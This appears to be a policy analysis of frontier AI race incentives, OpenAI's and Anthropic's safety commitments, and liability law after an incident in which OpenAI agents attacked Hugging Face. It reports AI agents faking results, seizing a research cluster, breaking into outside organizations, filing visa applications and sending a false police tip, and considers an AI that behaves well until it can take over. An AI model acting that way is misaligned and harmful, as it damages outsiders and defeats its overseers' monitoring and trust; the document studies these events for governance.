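OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes more lasting changes. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe. It requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The halt system would have helped little in July without better monitoring, because nobody at OpenAI knew there was an attack to stop.

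OpenAI did not say in its announcements what the pauses cost, but METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks that models can handle, allow a rough estimate of the lost progress. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a two-week delay leaves a developer's models with horizons about 8% shorter than they would otherwise have. This estimate overstates the loss from the first pause if other research continued, and it leaves out the longer delay to the largest run. Even so, OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by September 11, less than four weeks after announcing the first pause.

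### Why OpenAI paused

OpenAI had good commercial reasons to improve its security. Agents that fake their results make its evaluations less informative, and agents that take over a research cluster can disrupt everything else running there. OpenAI also has to keep its researchers, who are scarce. Siddiqui reports that resignations and public warnings from former staff preceded its talk of a slowdown in September. When the victims are outsiders, the risk of losing researchers may restrain a developer more than its customers do.

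Self-interest is a less convincing explanation for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Demand already exceeded OpenAI's capacity, so the company had an obvious commercial reason to release a better model. The federal review process was voluntary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), and Jain cited the company's own standard in explaining the decision. The decision looks more like the judgment of people inside OpenAI, although avoiding another embarrassing incident was also in the company's interest.

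Political pressure was growing at the same time. Members of Congress had expressed alarm, the White House had followed the incident, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had briefed federal lawmakers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI announced the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. The timing suggests that political pressure may have influenced the announcement, but the safety tests may simply have finished that week.

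Altman's proposal is better evidence about the incentives. At a staff meeting in September, he discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival developers. If slowing down had been profitable, OpenAI could have done it alone. OpenAI presumably expected to fall behind if it paused and its competitors didn't.

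## Anthropic's safety commitments under competition

Anthropic's strategy assumes that a developer can take more care than its rivals, still succeed commercially, and lead them to copy its safeguards. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls this a "race to the top". In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, and in September Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down together.

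### Why racing firms cut oversight

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of the problem. In it, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e, called enmity, is how much the team minds losing.

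Suppose the teams don't know how capable anyone is, including themselves. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. In return, a disaster becomes more likely by ε if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n, so the cost is ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, at

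s = μ / (e × n)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With two teams and μ and e both equal to 1, safety settles at 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If the two teams minded losing only half as much, they would choose full safety.

The risk is higher when teams know more. It rises from 50% to 67% if each of the two teams knows its own capability, because a team that knows it is weak gambles more. It is also 67% if all capabilities are public. The leader can then be only as safe as its lead allows (s is the lead divided by e), so a close race is the most dangerous kind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some experimental support for the idea that losing ground encourages risk-taking. Participants' position in the race affected how safely they played, but this finding came from exploratory analysis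 of a short, stylised game in which the risks fell on the players themselves.

An example with invented figures shows why the firms don't simply stop. Two firms compete for a market worth $100 billion. If both keep full oversight, or both cut it, each has an even chance of winning. If only one cuts oversight, it has an 80% chance. Each firm that cuts oversight also creates a separate 10% chance of a disaster that destroys the market for both. The table gives expected profits in billions of dollars, with the row firm's first.

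| | Rival keeps full oversight | Rival cuts oversight |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm keeps full oversight** | 50, 50 | 18, 72 |
| **Firm cuts oversight** | 72, 18 | 40.5, 40.5 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each firm earns more by cutting oversight, whatever its rival does. Both therefore cut it and expect $40.5 billion each, although each could expect $50 billion if both kept full oversight.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on LessWrong, objects that the game changes when disaster is likely enough or bad enough. If each cut in the example carried a 50% chance of disaster, a firm with a careful rival would expect only $40 billion from cutting, so it would rather stay careful too. If it expected its rival to cut, it would still cut, because it would expect $12.5 billion from cutting and $10 billion from staying careful. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which restraint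 can last if each side trusts the other, but that assurance is hard to provide.

The objection is correct, but it helps less with companies than with people who fear for their lives. In the example, the game changes only when the chance of disaster from one firm's cut exceeds 37.5%, because the firms count only lost profit. The essay counts the disaster itself as a loss. If that loss is nine times the gain from winning, a 10% risk is enough to make restraint stable. Whether restraint is stable therefore depends heavily on whether executives consider what a catastrophe would mean to them as human beings or only what their company could lose, which is at most everything it has.

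Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, give each firm in the race a limited budget, so that resources spent on speed are not available for safety. In their model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms spend a larger share on speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a critical number of firms, the expected value of reaching AGI is negative, but firms keep racing because one that dropped out would still suffer from a rival's catastrophe. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes a catastrophe more or less likely depends on whether the number of firms is above or below that critical number.

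Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that a competing firm may delay deployment to learn from its rivals' experiments, although a first-mover advantage can still cause premature deployment. Premature deployment becomes more likely as the firms' technologies become more alike.

The theory also offers some hope for a company like Anthropic. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm credibly commits to moving cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, and all can end up better off. How much they would slow down is less certain. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that each put half of their computing power into making models more capable. When one lab almost stops this work, the other two reduce their share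 only to 35%. This achieves 27% of the risk reduction that the industry would get if all three labs followed the same rule. If the prize for winning were smaller, the rivals could respond to modest restraint by speeding up.

### From a promise to pause to a recommendation

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP) is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The first version, from September 2023, matched levels of model capability with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic committed to pause training more powerful models, or "delay the deployment of new models", whenever it could not meet the required level. The company called this commitment perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect" in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies.

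Anthropic's promise not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards always had an exception. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, explain that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, extended this to cases where a competitor reached a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic did little to publicise the exception. In May 2025, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" such models without adequate safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the next revision, concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had been easy to get the impression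 that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast".

The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry-wide recommendations now include strong arguments that a model won't cause a catastrophe, and security good enough to stop most governments from stealing it. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It kept the ASL-3 safeguards against chemical and biological weapons that it had activated in May 2025. It also promised to publish a list of safety goals, which it does not regard as hard commitments, and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

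Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if it has strong evidence that all its leading competitors can show that their own risks are contained. The promise doesn't cover the case where Anthropic is level with a careless rival. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when capabilities are public, the leader takes the least care in a close race, so the promise doesn't apply where it would be most useful.

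Anthropic (2026) gives several reasons for the change. Tests had proved too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a threshold. The company could no longer argue convincingly that its models' biological risks were low, but it couldn't show that they were high either. By the time it finished a longer laboratory study, more powerful models were available. Governments had also moved slowly, and some of the higher safeguards might be impossible for one company to provide. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organisation RAND describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

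The main reason was competition. Anthropic argues that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as Futurism reports. The argument is reasonable, but almost any competitor could make it, and if all of them do, none will pause. Anthropic answers that the industry needs outside governance, which is consistent with the race models. Williams and Freund think Anthropic has lobbied less for stronger regulation than that answer implies it should.

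Critics mostly accept that the collective problem is real, but they disagree about what Anthropic gave up. Williams and Freund believe the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because a worrying report will not attract public attention as a pause would have. They also fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. But they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and on balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. Chris Painter of METR, who read an early draft, took a bleaker view. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic "believes it needs to shift into triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk are not keeping up.

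The old policy also gave Anthropic a financial reason to conclude that its models hadn't crossed a threshold, because crossing one would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. Anthropic says that when the evidence was ambiguous, it added the safeguards as a precaution. It could afford to do so at ASL-3, but might not have been able to at the next level.

Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause before it had to decide whether to honour it. The company says that the situation it feared, in which it would stop while careless rivals went ahead, had not yet arisen. Still, the episode shows how weak the commitment was as a signal to competitors. A promise to pause can slow rivals down only if they believe that the company will keep it when doing so becomes expensive. Anthropic could rewrite the RSP whenever its board approved, and only its reputation would suffer. The changelog in the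 July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions since February.

### Evidence for a race to the top

OpenAI and Google DeepMind copied Anthropic's policy within months by adopting similar frameworks, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have done so. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union then drew on these frameworks for their own rules. Some companies also added bioweapons filters like Anthropic's. The filters are better evidence for the race to the top than the frameworks are, because they cost money to run and can annoy customers.

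In October 2026 Amodei defended Anthropic more directly, listing nine decisions that he said had cost the company commercially but made AI safer. He was replying to Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, who had criticised Anthropic's response to the backlash over an AI safety bill that it had drafted. *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the decisions included turning away firms controlled from China, keeping strict biological safeguards, and helping with California's AI safety law, SB 53.

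The most impressive example is the delay of Mythos. Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Before June, it gave access only to a few organisations that defend computer systems against attack. Amodei wrote that "we likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Four months is a long time in this market, because at the rate METR measured, the length of task public models can handle more than doubles in that time.

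The delay was probably a real sacrifice, though a smaller one than a pause in development. Anthropic could keep training better models while customers waited, and selected partners were already using Mythos. The time gained was also limited. By October, Anthropic itself said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws.

The RSP had little to do with Anthropic's decision to hold back the model. Williams and Freund point out that the February revision dropped its references to cyber operations, and Anthropic lists cyber offence on its Transparency Hub under a separate framework that it wrote to comply with the law. So in the same month that Anthropic gave up its general promise to pause, it began holding back a model over a danger that the new policy didn't cover. This suggests its executives' judgment restrained it more than its written commitments did.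 Outsiders can't rely on such judgment in advance, and it could change with the company's finances or leadership.

Anthropic's refusal to serve Chinese-controlled firms is harder to assess. Anthropic gives up revenue by doing so and may prevent some misuse, but this doesn't mean it watches its models more closely. The refusal also fits the company's view that authoritarian governments should not lead in AI, so Anthropic might have made the same choice without any concern about oversight.

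Amodei also said that the strategy works only if the company following it is at the frontier. This limits how much safety the strategy can deliver. Anthropic can accept a four-month delay when it leads by several months, but with a longer delay it would lose the position that is supposed to make rivals take notice.

Some Anthropic researchers doubt that the company has struck the right balance between safety and competition. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned in September 2026, accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, supported Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, though he considers the risk from current models low. Samuel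 Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight research, said in a personal capacity that commercial pressure was one reason companies kept pushing ahead.

Marks and Hubinger still worked at Anthropic and had little to gain personally from criticising their own industry. But none of the three identified a specific check that Anthropic had skipped to save money or time. The nearest thing to an example in City AM's article is a Financial Times report that the UK's AI Security Institute did not get access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. The British government responded that the institute continued to work closely with Anthropic.

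Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and pointed to its testing and to the RSP, which City AM describes as setting out when to slow development. Since February, however, Anthropic has promised to delay in only two situations.

### Whether customers and investors pay for safety

Amodei presented the nine decisions on his list as costly, which makes them good evidence of Anthropic's intentions but does little to show that customers will pay enough for safety. The market even seems to discourage strict biological safeguards. Amodei said that biologists joke about how strict Anthropic's are and that rivals sometimes use this as a selling point against it.

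The economics of externalities would predict this. When the filter blocks a biologist's harmless question, the biologist loses an afternoon's work, while the benefit of stopping a bioweapon goes to everyone, including people who have never used Claude. The biologist has no more reason to pay extra for that filter than any other member of the public. The same customer might well pay for a model that makes fewer mistakes in data analysis. If companies can sell reliability as "safety", that doesn't show that anyone will pay to protect strangers. The Hugging Face incident showed that a developer can harm an outsider and still have more customers than it can serve.

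Investors could in theory do better, since a catastrophe would destroy the value of their shares, but their behaviour is hard to interpret. Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading for potentially record-breaking stock market listings in September, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), but OpenAI said it would not go public this year while it continued its safety work. It may have expected new shareholders to resent the cost of that work, or to pay less for a company with unsolved safety problems. The second explanation would mean that investors were rewarding safety.

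Anthropic's structure suggests that it does not rely on investors to demand caution. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, has the power to elect board members and eventually a majority of the board. This arrangement is meant partly to protect Anthropic's mission from "short-term commercial and shareholder pressures".

### Proposals to agree on a pace

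By September 2026, Amodei had concluded that investing in safety was no longer enough, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer, and the Hugging Face incident had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He argues that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

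Amodei proposes three steps. The first, which Anthropic committed to immediately, is to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. These could range from a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, to a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, which Amodei considers much harder to achieve. Altman, Elon Musk and other industry leaders also said that development needed to slow down.

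Gan's model gives an idea of why they would want a joint agreement. Let V be the amount by which one more month of delay reduces the total danger. Under a rule that binds every lab, delay is worthwhile to the industry as long as V is at least r, the monthly cost of waiting. A lab that decides alone accepts the month only if V is at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of labs, π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner as a prize, and κ measures how strongly the odds of winning depend on arriving early. With three labs, r at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, a lab will not wait unless a month's delay removes about 8.3 percentage points of cumulative danger. Under the common rule, 0.25 is enough. Most of the difference comes from the prize, and a smaller part from the fact that each lab counts only a third of the danger it adds.

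In this example, racing labs pass through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The common rule would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the chance to 6%. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, because Gan took the 75% from another group's scenario and chose the parameter κ to make the labs race at the assumed speed. The rule would also leave only 0.06% of computing power for capability research, which is close to a ban. A delay of at most 12 months, which is nearer to what Amodei has in mind, would lower the risk only to 47%.

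Firms might hold back without a binding rule if the danger were great enough. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two profit-maximising firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the danger of getting ahead of safety research is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. In between, either outcome can be an equilibrium. If the industry is in that middle range, public statements like those of September could help by changing what each firm expects of the others. But the firms in the model fear only the loss of their own profits, so they may race at levels of danger that the public would not accept.

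Secrecy makes restraint harder. When firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information increases the danger, but the teams in their model choose once and can't react, so they can use information only to decide how much to gamble. Real developers can respond to one another over months, so Fudenberg and Koh's result is the better guide here. This supports Amodei's decision to start with outside evaluators.

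### The antitrust obstacle

Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back better products. If the leading labs agreed to release new models more slowly, each could sell its current model for longer before a rival released a better one, and customers would wait longer for improvements. The labs could sincerely believe AI is dangerous and still profit from the agreement. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics warn government intervention could mainly protect incumbent firms.

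Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". Altman said that companies did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. Both can be right, because the legal risk depends on what the companies agree to do. Gan cites US Justice Department guidance that applies a "rule of reason" to qualifying research ventures and standard-setting, weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. Shared safety tests have a good chance of being allowed under that approach. A joint cap on the speed of research is much closer to an agreement to restrict output, so companies would most need the government's permission for that.

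In their first agreement, the White House Accord of September 29, 2026, six AI and chip companies promised safety controls and audits but set no limit on how fast they develop AI. Gan expects the accord to lower the risk somewhat by improving safety work, but to leave each lab's incentive to speed up unchanged.

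## Relying on liability: the US administration's approach and its limits

In autumn 2026 the Trump administration presented existing liability law, which creates a legal duty to pay for harm, as a main tool of AI safety. Companies that expect to pay for the accidents their AI systems cause should be willing to buy oversight to prevent those accidents, so the government doesn't have to decide which safeguards they need.

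### What the administration said

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the government would not become a "liability shield" for AI developers (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). He said OpenAI's management was responsible for the Hugging Face attack and that the labs "can slow down any time they want to". He also told Congress that the surest way to keep AI products safe was to make their creators liable for them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, likewise argues that existing liability laws would work better than new rules. President Trump went further and said the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand (Eastland, 2026, *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

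On October 9 the administration's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and "remedy any and all harm". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, trace this demand to Anthropic's report that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications to the State Department, and to a false tip about a murder that police in Philadelphia had received from an Anthropic model. The task force called its demand "not optional" but named no penalties. It discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, on October 15, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

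Neither incident did much damage. Kahn (2026) notes in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* that the State Department never processed the applications and that the police flagged the tip as spam. If a court had made Anthropic pay for the actual harm, the company would therefore have owed almost nothing. The demand for disclosure is still useful, because nobody can sue over a break-in they don't know about. When Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organizations during tests, two of the three had not noticed.

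### What current law covers

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes unauthorized access to computers a crime and lets victims sue. It generally requires proof that the defendant acted knowingly or intentionally, and no court has decided how to apply that test when an AI agent breaks in by itself. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (*AI Gone Rogue*, 2026) suggest using the law's provision on reckless damage. They argue that a company could be reckless if it ran a highly capable hacking model with its safeguards off and some connection to the internet. They also cite a 1991 ruling that upheld Robert Morris's conviction for releasing a self-replicating program, which spread and caused damage without further direction from him.

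A weakness of this theory is that the break-in must still be intentional, because the provision applies to someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorization and recklessly causes damage. Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers, whereas nobody at OpenAI told its agents to attack Hugging Face. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) treats an agent that does what nobody anticipated or authorized as the hardest case to prosecute, but adds that ignored warnings or disabled safety controls could change the analysis. A prosecutor could point to both at OpenAI. Ryan Calo, co-director of the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, doubts that a criminal case would succeed, but thinks it should now be easier to prove that a company could have anticipated such an attack.

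Victims have better prospects in civil court. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that state tort law (the law of compensation for wrongful harm) and the Federal Trade Commission's powers over unfair practices could both apply, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). California recently barred defendants from escaping liability solely because an AI system acted autonomously, though victims still have to prove the rest of their case. But Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that an agent might do something for which a person could go to prison, and that current law might hold nobody responsible.

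Two proposals in Congress would settle some of these questions. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want developers to be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment, with criminal as well as civil penalties for hacking. A draft by Representative Lori Trahan would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, and would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care (Nicholas Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, Semafor, 2026).

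In November, without waiting for Congress, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's unfair competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks court orders instead of damages. If the groups win, a judge would decide what the companies must do, which is close to the regulation the administration hoped to avoid.

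Liability can lead companies to document their decisions instead of paying for better oversight. In their legal advice to companies, Cohen and colleagues recommend recording the reasons for every decision to reduce safeguards, because a documented risk analysis can be an effective defence. Writing down its reasons may make a company more careful. But a memo costs much less than a monitoring system, and if it works nearly as well in court, some companies will write the memo and not pay for the monitoring.

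The European Union depends less on lawsuits than the United States does, because its AI Act imposes safety duties before anything goes wrong. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have helped victims by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes software producers liable, without proof of fault, for defective products put on the market from December 9, 2026. But it compensates only individuals, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not use it.

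### How liability should make firms careful

The economist Steven Shavell set out the standard theory in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Under negligence, a firm pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care, whereas under strict liability it pays however careful it was. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger as examples of activities subject to strict liability. Both can hurt other people even when the person responsible takes every reasonable precaution. He thinks the law should treat frontier AI development the same way.

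For the agent in the first section, society does best with four reviewers at $100,000 each. A strictly liable firm pays for both the reviewers and the harm, so it faces the same costs as society and hires four. Under a negligence rule, the firm also hires four if the court sets the standard correctly, because hiring only three would save $100,000 in wages but leave it owing $250,000 in expected damages.

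The two rules differ in who bears the $125,000 of expected harm that remains. Suppose the agent earns the firm $450,000 a year before these costs. Under negligence, the firm pays only for its reviewers, makes $50,000 and keeps the agent running, although society as a whole loses $75,000. Under strict liability, the firm would bear that loss and shut the agent down. Strict liability therefore discourages activities that are too dangerous even when the firm is careful.

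Negligence also depends on what a court can recognize as reasonable care. A judge can find out whether a developer switched on its monitors, but would struggle to tell whether it should have spent another $100 million developing better ones. Hawthorne asks in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the danger. If no known safeguard would have prevented an accident, a careful developer may owe nothing. Strict liability would give the developer a reason to create the missing safeguard or wait until one exists. Ohm also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers.

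Kahn warns that strict liability could curtail open-source AI and push AI companies into their customers' businesses. Both effects are plausible, because a developer that must pay for every misuse will want to control how people use its models, which it can't do once anyone can download them.

Liability could also discourage racing, because it applies to every competitor. In the earlier example of two racing firms, each could gain up to $22.5 billion by cutting oversight, with a 10% chance of causing a disaster. If the firm responsible had to pay more than $225 billion in damages, both firms would keep full oversight. But the market they are competing for is worth only $100 billion, so it's possible that neither could pay that much.

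### When the loss is larger than the firm

Shavell analysed this difficulty in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose a developer has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $10 trillion loss, so the expected harm is $10 billion a year. A safeguard that removes the risk costs $2 billion a year, so society would gain a net $8 billion a year from it. But the developer has $500 billion in assets and can't lose more than that, so its expected liability is $0.5 billion a year and it refuses to buy the safeguard. It would need at least $2 trillion in assets for the purchase to make financial sense.

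Liability works much better for smaller disasters. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines whether frontier AI firms could pay damages of about $20 billion, much of which insurers could feasibly cover. The developer in the example could pay that much, so it would have a reason to prevent such a loss.

Strict liability can even do worse than negligence here. Suppose another safeguard costs $0.4 billion and halves the risk of the $10 trillion loss. Under strict liability, it would cut the developer's expected payment from $0.5 billion to $0.25 billion, saving less than it costs. Under negligence, if a court would accept the safeguard as reasonable care, buying it would free the developer from liability and save the full $0.5 billion, so the developer would buy it. Supporters of strict liability therefore need an additional remedy for the largest risks.

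### Other limits of lawsuits

Victims may be unable to show what caused their loss. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, imagine a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates further agents, which copy large amounts of protected material. Nobody can sue the agents, because they are not legal persons, and the user's request was too general to prove intent. Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts examine the system's goals, predictions and safety features as evidence of the choices people made in building and using it. That might work when good records exist, but the evidence will weaken if agents' written reasoning becomes less informative.

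Liability may also be hard to assign, because the developer and the user both shape what an agent does. If each expects the other to pay, both may take too little care. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes making the developer alone strictly liable for catastrophes, up to a limit, following the precedent of nuclear power. It argues that developers can prevent such accidents most cheaply, and that a firm's assets already limit what it can pay. This would simplify lawsuits, but a user with no liability would have less reason to supervise its agents. A limit set well below the developer's assets would also weaken the developer's incentive to prevent accidents.

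Courts are slow to clarify how much care the law requires. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that the vast majority of tort cases end in dismissal or settlement, so very few set a precedent. A settlement still costs the company money, but other companies learn little from it about the standard they must meet. If a case reached judgment three years after the accident, the technology involved would be long out of date. At the rate METR measured, the length of task that AI agents can handle would by then have doubled ten times, to about a thousand times what it was.

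Finally, a developer would never pay damages if its AI killed everyone or destroyed the government, including the courts. Its expected liability for these outcomes is therefore zero, however likely they are.

### Weil's punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes charging developers for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens. He argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters so large that compensation would be impossible. Under his proposal, when a developer causes a smaller accident that reveals such a danger, courts would add punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's own loss.

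In the trillion-dollar example, the developer could not pay $9.5 billion of the $10 billion in expected annual harm. Suppose the same weakness also creates a 10% chance each year of a near miss that does $20 million of damage. If every near miss brought punitive damages of $95 billion, the developer's expected costs would rise by $9.5 billion a year. It could afford the award, and it would now buy the $2 billion safeguard.

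A developer might instead find a cheap way to prevent near misses without making a catastrophe any less likely. It could, for instance, block its agents from the few websites where they had caused trouble before. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agrees that liability could lead companies to eliminate the warning signs and leave the danger in place. He therefore wants the award to depend heavily on how far the precautions that prevent the smaller harm would also prevent the larger one. A simple version of this idea is

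D = ε × U / p

where D is the punitive award, U the expected annual harm that the developer could never pay for, and p the yearly chance of a near miss. ε is the percentage by which the catastrophic risk falls when precautions reduce the risk of a near miss by 1%. If ε is 1, D is $95 billion, as before. If it is 0.2, D falls to $19 billion. A near miss that had nothing to do with the catastrophic risk would bring no extra damages.

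The serious difficulty is that courts would have to estimate these quantities, which nobody knows. If one expert witness put the yearly chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 10,000, the resulting awards would differ tenfold. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) objects that damages set this way would be a noisy signal and might do little to make developers more careful. It argues instead for accurate risk-based pricing through a government indemnification program, though that would require estimating the same risks.

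The proposal may also be unconstitutional. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the victim's compensation. In the example, they are 4,750 times as large. Legislation that set out the formula in advance would give developers fairer warning, but it might not satisfy the courts.

Large awards could also make companies less willing to look for near misses. Anthropic found its July incidents by searching its own test records after OpenAI's disclosure. It would have had much less reason to search if each discovery could cost it $95 billion. Courts could reduce awards for companies that report incidents promptly and increase them for those that conceal incidents, but outsiders would still need a way to detect concealment.

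Weil concedes that his proposal deters only disasters associated with smaller, more likely incidents. If near misses were as rare as the disaster, at 1 in 1,000 a year, damages for each would have to be $9.5 trillion. The developer could pay only $500 billion, so its total expected liability would be about $1 billion a year, and it would again refuse the safeguard. An AI system that behaved well until it was able to take over might produce no near misses at all.

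Even so, Weil sees liability as more than a stopgap. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued that tort law should mostly fill gaps until the government regulates AI. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) replies that liability directly addresses the core problem of developers imposing risks on others. That is a good reason to use it wherever victims can sue and companies can pay. But his own concession suggests that policy must rely mainly on something else for a disaster that comes without warning. He has since described a broader framework that also includes strict liability and compulsory insurance.

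### Friedman's shared residual liability

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025), Benjamin Gil Friedman proposes that if a developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay all the damages, the other frontier developers would pay the rest in proportion to their riskiness. He models this on the state guaranty associations through which American insurers cover one another's failures. Sharing liability would give developers a financial reason to watch one another and to share safety techniques.

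Suppose four other developers, each also with $500 billion in assets, share liability with the one in the example. Together the five could pay $2.5 trillion, so their combined expected liability for this risk is $2.5 billion a year. The dangerous developer still won't pay $2 billion for the safeguard by itself, but if each of the five contributes $0.4 billion, each avoids $0.5 billion of expected liability, so each gains. Because even the whole industry can pay only a quarter of a $10 trillion loss, the five would not buy a safeguard that cost $3 billion, although society would benefit from it.

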